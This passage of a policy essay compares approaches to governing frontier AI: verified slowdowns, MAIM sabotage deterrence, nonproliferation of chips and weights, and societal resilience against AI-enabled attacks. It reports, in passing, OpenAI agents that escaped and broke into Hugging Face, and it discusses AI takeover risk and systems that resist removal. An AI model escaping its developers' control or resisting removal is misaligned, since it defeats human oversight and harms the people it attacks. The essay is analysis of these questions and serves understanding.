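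Inspectors who saw this much could enforce finer rules than a limit on FLOP. They could examine the jobs using the most compute and check whether AI systems were doing research into better AI. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop them from starting training runs. They could permit post-training that makes a model harder to misuse or better at medicine, but refuse runs that would make it much more capable in general. To catch secret projects, the two governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips each side had declared, and look at satellite images and electricity use.

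The claim that none of this needs new technology has some support. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that physical access to data centres can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist. They also warned that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, and that several smaller data centres might together carry out a large training run. An inspector in a company's head office would not see a training run divided in this way.

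The AI Futures Project starts with rules that the US government could impose on US companies without waiting for China. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. A looser version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

The obvious way for companies to cheat would be to label ordinary research as safety research, and a regulator would struggle to tell the difference. So the project would require companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The project would begin with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the rule worked. It would also forbid companies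 from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, because a friendly customer could otherwise do their research for them.

Another option would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The faster AI was improving, the more this rule would slow it down. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development might accept the rule because they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

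The AI Futures Project's preferred rule, if governments could run it well, is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This figure comes from an illustrative calculation, which assumes that the most dangerous stretch of development would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month. The project admits that this is enormously high by aviation standards. Scher and colleagues call a 10% risk unacceptable, so they would consider a policy that left a 40% chance of takeover a failure. The AI Futures Project treats it as the best that one country might manage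 alone, and would prefer an international agreement.

Amodei proposed pacing AI development rather than halting it. Like Sharp, he thought the escape of OpenAI's agents had done little damage. But in his September essay he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

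Amodei's November plan would put this into legislation. He wants frontier companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's. He also wants speed limits on AI improving itself and on the frontier as a whole. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this could grow. The AI Futures Project's nine months is three times the longest wait in Amodei's proposed law and about 20 times Anthropic's current one.

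How long a pause should last, whether months or decades, depends largely on who will do the safety research. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee speaking for himself, argues that each stage of development needs enough time to make the next one safe, and that AI systems can help with this work. The AI Futures Project likewise wants to save most of the delay for late in the process, when AI will be more useful to safety researchers.

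Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level systems may be unable to solve the alignment problem quickly, and systems clever enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build. They also doubt that defences would save society if the gamble failed, because for some technologies attack may take far fewer resources than defence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives them some support on this last point. It acknowledges that plans for resilience against loss of control are "less developed" and need much more work.

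If AI can safely do much of the alignment research, halting early gives up the best tool for ending the halt, but if it can't, a plan to slow down later may not take effect until after the dangerous system exists.

### Policing research

Research is hard to police because much of it needs little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two prominent models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement would let anyone have twice that much without supervision.

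Scher answers that a discovery made on eight chips does not by itself produce a better frontier model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need to test them at scale, where inspectors are more likely to notice. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run, anyone who had secretly found a better method would reveal it by using it on a monitored cluster.

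The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, and expects most of them to obey the law. He guesses that criminalising the research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would mean that a threefold gain took a decade instead of a year. Scher calls his range speculative, and progress might not slow in proportion, particularly if the researchers who carried on were among the best.

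Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations and AI systems that review code. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most promising ways to find covert projects. The hardest problem is a secret data centre, and automation makes it worse. A secret project has to recruit people who might talk as long as research needs human experts, but once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips. Inspectors could monitor an AI system more closely than they could decently monitor a person, but they would have to find it first. Scher remains unsure how easy verification would be, whereas AI Frontiers presents a slowdown as only a question of political will. That optimism is reasonable for inspecting known companies, but a ban on research also has to reach people and machines that nobody has declared.

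### Secrets and power

An inspector who can verify what a company is doing can also learn how the company does it. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can break in through software or the hardware supply chain. Letting in Chinese inspectors would therefore add less to the leaks than it seems.

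This is a good reply as long as security stays bad. But the AI Futures Project wants companies to use a slowdown to improve security, partly so that China cannot steal their most capable models. As security improved, an inspector's access would become more valuable to a rival. A country might also learn enough from inspections to move faster after leaving the agreement.

Designers can reduce the problem but not remove it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would view data under supervision and could not remove storage devices. Scher suggests AI reviewers that report only whether code breaks a rule, though both sides would have to trust that the reviewers were competent and that nobody had tampered with them. Military computing sites would be especially awkward to inspect, so Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access there. They admit that other members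 might see this as unfair.

Their agreement would also give governments a great deal of power over people who had done nothing wrong. Governments would track researchers' jobs, interview them, and decide which ideas they could publish. Scher himself lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the dangers. The MIRI draft replies that continuing development would concentrate power much more. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

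This comparison depends on superintelligence being a real prospect. Someone who thinks it is a century away would compare the agreement with life today and see new surveillance with little benefit. Even people who accept the comparison have reason to want tighter safeguards than the draft provides, because a system of control can be less bad than the alternative and still be seriously abused.

The milder plans raise the question of power in a different form. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely. But he asked why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November plan partly addresses this objection with its call for legislation, but the head of a leading company is still writing the first draft.

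Giving the job to government also has dangers. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk, but warns that a government could use it to punish a company it disliked, because bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. Fixed shares of compute would be cruder but would apply to every company alike.

The international version would be harder to correct than either. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's director could change a limit for 30 days in an emergency, but keeping the change would need the Executive Council's approval. The council would have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could keep a mistaken restriction in force worldwide. The authors see the difficulty of loosening limits as a strength, because they expect commercial and political pressure to raise them.

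## The argument for keeping dangerous AI from most actors

The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China letting inspectors into each other's data centres. Some people who doubt that this will happen accept that the great powers will build the most capable AI, but try to keep it from everyone else. The fullest version of this position is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier of training data. The paper rejects a moratorium and instead proposes deterrence between great powers and nonproliferation towards everyone else, two ideas borrowed from the nuclear age.

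### Deterrence by sabotage

The deterrence half adapts mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power knows its enemy could still destroy it after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that alone possessed superintelligence might invent weapons that overwhelmed every rival, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everybody. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing.

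MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the attacks as an escalation ladder, running from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and missile strikes to wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest attacks gives the other side chances to back down. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research and development without humans. To keep deterrence stable, states would discuss their thresholds for attack, build data centres far from cities, and avoid hardening them too much. Each side's project would remain exposed, as each side's cities were under MAD.

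Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Suppose launching a first strike means a loss of I, and the strike has a probability p of disarming the enemy, which would bring a gain of V. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and does damage D. Striking is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D) / p. With I at 1 and D at 100, V must exceed about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, but 910 if it has a 10% chance. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore protect both sides, and this protection grows with the damage that retaliation would do.

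In the same paper's model of an AI race, D does not affect a state's decision to race. Holding back does not make a catastrophe less likely, because a rival may cause one anyway, so fear of disaster gives a state no reason to wait. MAIM can be read as an attempt to create such a reason by penalizing whoever races.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

The nonproliferation half borrows from controls on fissile material and is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, so that such groups could not train dangerous models themselves. Developers would guard their models' weights, because a thief who copied them would have the trained model without having to train it. They would also build in safeguards so that customers could not get help with a pathogen or a cyberattack just by asking. Publishing the weights would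 undo much of this, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose a red line against releasing the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology.

*Superintelligence Strategy* concedes that security strong enough to keep out a superpower is implausible. Its deterrence plan, MAIM, depends on this weakness, because rival states must be able to spy on a project and damage it. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Developers would have to keep criminals out while remaining vulnerable to foreign intelligence services. The gap in hacking ability between the two may be narrow, and it will shrink if AI makes criminals better at hacking, which is one of the dangers the strategy is supposed to address.

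### Amodei's case against a ban on open weights

Amodei also wants to deny dangerous AI to others, but his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or carry out extreme repression. His second concern is cyberattacks, biological attacks and poorly aligned models. He explained this in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, after reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

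Amodei asks the United States not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips, so he argues that it cannot build more powerful models than the US without American chips.

He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This takes much less compute than training from scratch. Amodei says distillation cannot put China ahead but can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, which partly defeats the chip controls. It also gets around the protection of model weights, because the copier doesn't need to steal them. The stronger model's developer has to distinguish copiers from ordinary customers.

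His remaining measure is mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He accepts that open-weight models may be riskier but thinks tests should determine whether a particular model is too dangerous. He considers models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not stop the people he is worried about. Terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US businesses, and authoritarian governments don't need to publish their models. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. The ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic is one of those companies, so his opposition to the ban is some evidence against the charge that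 he uses safety to hold back rivals, although a crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic's products.

The argument is good against a ban on use but weaker against a rule on release, which would apply to a developer before any terrorist could download the model. Amodei himself fears that AI could soon help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A rule against releasing models that fail their tests would bring his position close to the virology red line of Hendrycks and colleagues.

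Hendrycks and colleagues disagree more with Amodei about China. They want neither superpower to dominate, while Amodei wants to keep China behind. By the logic of MAIM, a state that expects to lose the race has the strongest reason to attack the leader, so successful chip controls might make sabotage more likely.

### Seeing a project and knowing when to act

Radar can detect a missile launch, but under MAIM a government would have to judge from outside whether a foreign company was about to automate its research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

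*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes how a government monitoring a rival's AI work could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or they might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, cost much less to develop than its American rivals and surprised senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Closer spying would help, but the information a spy needs to judge a project can also be used to copy it.

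A false alarm can bring a military close to using force, as happened in spring 2026 over a ship rather than a data centre. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that the US military quickly prepared to intercept the vessel by force.

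Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but mistaken suspicions do more harm if governments have a policy of attacking when suspicious enough. Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections, which states would accept under the threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, and it needs the inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already see enough to begin, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and security at most labs is lax. This answers MIRI's objection, but only while data centres stay hard to hide and lab security stays lax.

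Even if a state could see all of a rival's AI progress, it would still have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving itself are arguably visible already, because coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering. Yet it would be hard to say exactly when a rival should have objected.

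Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful. However, both examples involve a distinct event, such as a power outage or an aircraft crossing a border, whereas there is no such event when a company hands a little more of its research to AI each week.

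The response also has to come in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. MIRI considers it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for anyone to identify and respond to, and Arnold cites a scenario in which the whole process takes minutes, hours or days. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no state gets the chance to seize a monopoly. MAIM would come too late in Arnold's fast scenario and have little to prevent in Mazarr's. MAIM suits a speed in between, which Delaney thinks is the likely one.

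### Would the threat deter anyone?

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an unwanted act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the act succeeds. Sabotage of an AI project is mainly denial, so it deters only if it is likely to make the project fail. MIRI doubts that it would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore the last clean copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian enrichment equipment, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

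Sabotage that succeeds only some of the time might not deter states, because the prize is so large. Suppose a state values sole possession of superintelligence at 100 times what the attempt would cost. On average, the attempt is worth making unless sabotage succeeds more than 99% of the time. A cautious government might give up at a much lower success rate, as MIRI acknowledges, but a frightened one might not. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) for the research organisation RAND, adds that a state which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so a state may as well try.

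Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest scheme that would delay a bid for dominance but not rule it out.

Stronger attacks would be more effective but riskier to threaten. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that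 if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching aid and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore can't use MAD's long record as evidence that MAIM would work. Iran also differs from the United States and China because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

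Delaney estimates the probability of each step, taking China as the state that falls behind. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give a probability of about 25%. The numbers are his own judgements about whether MAIM will happen, not whether it is desirable. Someone who thinks the alignment problem is nearly hopeless without a long delay might welcome MAIM, while someone more afraid of nuclear war would not.

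The critics would repair the scheme in incompatible ways. MIRI would move the red line back to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which comes close to the halt it already favours. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient, whereas MAIM calls for keeping it vulnerable.

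### Whether the capability stays expensive

The nonproliferation half does not depend on MAIM, and Wildeford and Delaney endorse it while doubting the rest. Its own weakness, as Toner objects, is that a given capability gets cheaper to develop every year. Guarding the weights of the first dangerous model does not help once a less careful developer can train its equal. Chip controls make more sense for Amodei's main purpose, keeping a rival state from the frontier, because frontier models remain expensive to develop.

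Testing has to cover the developers most likely to skip it. Amodei says it would have to be global to be effective, with the agreement of even the Chinese Communist Party, and he thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue, gives him some support. Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines so that attackers cannot pick whichever country's models are least restricted. Qi Haotian, from the Chinese side, agrees that both countries need to prevent such attacks. Michael O'Hanlon is warier because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint of nuclear plants, and a way to verify the ban on biological weapons has proved hard to find.

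Qi also wants cooperation to build up other countries' capacities, "not technological exclusion". Amodei proposes asking China to submit its models to testing while denying it the chips to catch up. Rivals can sometimes cooperate while competing. Washington and Moscow negotiated the NPT while building up their arsenals, but that treaty did not require either to stay behind the other.

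## The argument for governing spread and building resilience

Toner agrees with supporters of nonproliferation that AI is improving at coding and science, that it could soon make very destructive attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that nobody can reliably stop them yet. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models away from most people indefinitely. She thinks trying to do so would fail and would damage freedom.

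### Using the time before a capability spreads

Her reason is that the cost of reaching a fixed capability keeps falling. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls on AI would therefore become both more intrusive and less effective, as they would in her imagined case of bombs that need less uranium every year.

Many supporters of open-source AI conclude from this that governments should leave models alone. Toner objects that the dangerous capability will still arrive. She wants governments to treat the adaptation buffer as a period of warning, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

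Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a new capability, or by predicting the capability before it appears so that work on defences starts sooner. Toner favours keeping new frontier models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent. To help with prediction, leading AI companies already run trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. By 2025, Toner thought the warning about novices making known pathogens was clear enough for work on defences to begin. Because she accepts some delay, she disagrees with many supporters of nonproliferation mainly about how long it should last and what it is for.

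She acknowledges that the plan could fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, during economic and geopolitical upheaval, she would not "particularly like our chances". Someone might find a technique that suddenly made models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Operators of power grids and water systems might take too long to overhaul their security. She leaves loss of control out of the argument because societies have often adapted to bad actors getting more powerful tools, but have no experience with machines more capable than people.

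Bernardi and colleagues set out a broader version of the idea in 2024. Costs had already fallen by then. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages. A developer builds a system, the system spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Policies on advanced AI mostly work on the first two stages. Adaptation takes the spread as given and works on the other three, through what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. If terrorists want to use AI to attack a power grid, states can make the attempt harder by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups, software makers can find and patch flaws before the attackers do, and cities can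 give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid.

Resilience, on this account, is a society's capacity to repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. This cycle can be very slow, as when governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely known. Unlike Toner, Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control as institutions hand decisions to AI. Their remedies include limits on automation in high-stakes work and agencies that remove harmful AI decision-makers. These would help with a company that relies too much on AI, but it is less clear that they would help with a system able to resist removal.

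### What defenders would do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. A hospital can resist cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login and regularly checking its systems for weaknesses. Dividing its network into segments lets staff shut off an infected part while the rest keeps working. Backups stored offline let it rebuild without paying a ransom, and reporting the attack helps other hospitals prepare. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), an attempt to measure resilience, points to a tension between preserving a system and changing it. For example, a hospital that restores its old network exactly as it was has recovered but remains vulnerable to the same attack.

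Companies that make DNA to order can help guard against engineered pathogens by screening orders for dangerous sequences. Public health agencies can watch for outbreaks, trace contacts and keep stocks of vaccines, antibiotics and protective equipment. Toner would add work on a universal flu vaccine and on antivirals that act against many viruses, because these might help even if nobody knew which pathogen to expect.

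Most of these measures would also be useful against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if AI turned out to be less dangerous than expected. However, the *International AI Safety Report* takes its examples from risks that did not involve AI, and finds little evidence on how well the measures would work against risks that do. Defences also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

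### Normal technology and extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor favour much the same policies, but they expect AI to change society far more slowly than Toner fears it might. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they predict that its main effects will take decades, as those of electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, not that it is unimportant.

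Proponents of resilience think safeguards inside a model will always be weak against misuse, because the purpose of a request is often unclear from the request itself. A marketer and a fraudster, for example, may both ask for a persuasive email. Proponents therefore think the main defences have to be where attacks reach their targets, in email filters, browsers and operating systems, or at the companies that sell DNA.

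This is also why they call nonproliferation brittle. It relies on one barrier, and if somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a cheap way to train an equivalent, there may be no other defense. Keeping AI in a few hands also means many products share the same model and its flaws. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan described measures as extraordinary interventions if they are precautionary, burden people not responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. An emergency order banning open-weight models before any attack would have all three features. Voluntary testing before release is much milder. They also call export controls on chips modest, though not much use for stopping a dangerous capability from spreading.

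Their test of responsibility is open to dispute. If a company's own tests show that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the company publishes the weights anyway, it bears some responsibility for how they are used. Kapoor and Narayanan have a stronger argument that controls will keep expanding. As a capability gets cheaper, a government that wants to contain it has to restrict more people, and the next powerful digital technology will prompt the same demands. They ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. The red line that Hendrycks and colleagues drew at expert-level virology is at least a partial answer.

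Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures to find money, agencies to work together and thousands of local organisations to act. They say the US government is bad at this after decades of accumulating procedures and veto points. Restricting a few AI companies, by contrast, may take only a presidential order, and it feels just because the burden falls on those who created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that governments which fail to prepare will rush into harsher and less effective measures. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect the same, and warn that if civilian agencies have no standards ready, security agencies could easily persuade leaders that a crackdown is the only choice.

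### Who would pay

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this means somebody else has to pay. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that few organisations have much reason to invest because the benefits are spread so widely, and AI developers bear only part of the cost of any harm. Microsoft and OpenAI created a Societal Resilience Fund of $2 million. The $500 billion pledged over four years to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, amounts to about $2 million every eight minutes. The OpenAI Foundation has promised far more, $25 billion, for a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience, so its contribution to resilience depends on how much of the money goes to that work.

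The organisations that most need security help are often the least able to buy it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes hospitals, utilities and port authorities with old systems and too few security staff. While skilled attackers were scarce, many of these organisations were safe because nobody targeted them. AI could remove that protection by making attacks cheap. Security companies have little incentive to design products for such small and varied customers, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to fund the tools and promise to buy those that meet a set standard. One US programme is already investing more than $40 million in software to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

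Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, propose a global tax on each AI product based on how much it might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They treat this risk as a form of pollution, a cost that neither producer nor customer pays. The revenue would fund detection and prevention, and developers could reduce their tax by building tools for defenders. Unlike a grant from general taxation, the tax would give companies a reason to make their models safer. But assessors would have to put a price on risks that Pan and Cheng admit nobody fully understands, and the tax would be hard to collect from a foreign developer that gives its model away.

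### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had praised *AI as Normal Technology* highly and agreed that the economy still looked normal, with average growth and unemployment under 5% more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. But he had doubts about AI that helps build better AI. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he also argues that AI's risks are emergent, meaning that even developers do not foresee them, and that this justifies rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

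Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that such surprises are normal, since cars and social media also had effects on society that nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. That is true, but it only addresses what people do with a technology. Carmakers did not foresee all the effects cars would have on cities, but they knew roughly how fast a car could go, whereas AI developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after training it. For a similar reason, a writer in *Prospect* who is sympathetic to the thesis worries that the word "normal" makes AI sound as understandable as earlier technologies.

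Unpredictable abilities are also a problem for Thompson's remedy. A regulator can block a product only for a danger that somebody has thought to test for, whereas backups and medical stockpiles may help against an attack that nobody foresaw. However, a company can withdraw a model that turns out to have a dangerous ability only if the weights aren't public. Unpredictable abilities are therefore a reason for both general defences and some caution about release.

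### Attacks that move faster than defence

Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured by the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they became standard defensive tools because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less secure, and that teenagers could take down major websites.

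The comparison with fuzzers is weaker for the newest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a way to use the flaw in an attack. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both. Fuzzers mostly find flaws, so their history is a weaker guide to what happens when one widely available tool can also write the attack.

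Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public at first. Under Project Glasswing it gave the model to 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, according to Just Security, so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. This was in effect an adaptation buffer, and its early results show that confirming and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 possible flaws. Of these, 1,587 had been confirmed as real and serious, and Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about an estimated 530. By 22 May they had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

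Attackers have no such backlog. Aspen Digital cites figures showing that they now exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day on average. For flaws that attackers are known to be using, the median time to a full fix has risen from 32 days to 43. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this the central risk, since attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders and face fewer barriers.

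Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform work slowly because organisations take years to change how they operate. But hospitals will be slow to adopt defensive AI for the same reason, while criminal gangs can start using AI without a long approval process. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers have this advantage and propose investing much more in defenders.

In Ee and Kraprayoon's account, governments would choose which defenders to help first, beginning with essentials such as power and water and with software that many sectors share. Developers and operators would then turn general models into tools that a water utility can run, testing them on digital replicas before using them on real pumps. Finally, engineers would install the tools on site. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that without such a programme, the buffer could pass unused. China's strict controls kept Covid-19 largely out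 of the country for two years, but too few of its vulnerable old people got vaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended.

Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company tried to investigate with commercial models. According to Aspen Digital, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so investigators turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may draw money away from upgrading vulnerable systems. The restrictions also may not hold for long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries,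 as an admission that nobody can now limit these capabilities to benign users.

### Harms that society cannot absorb

Leicht and Phillips-Robins think Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because a few weeks' head start may be enough to patch important software. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient buildings take far longer, and the two writers consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that there would be nothing normal about a world where anyone with a computer could engineer a weapon deadlier than a nuclear bomb.

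Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI mainly supplies information. An attacker still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions. Governments can make those steps harder now by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, without restricting AI.

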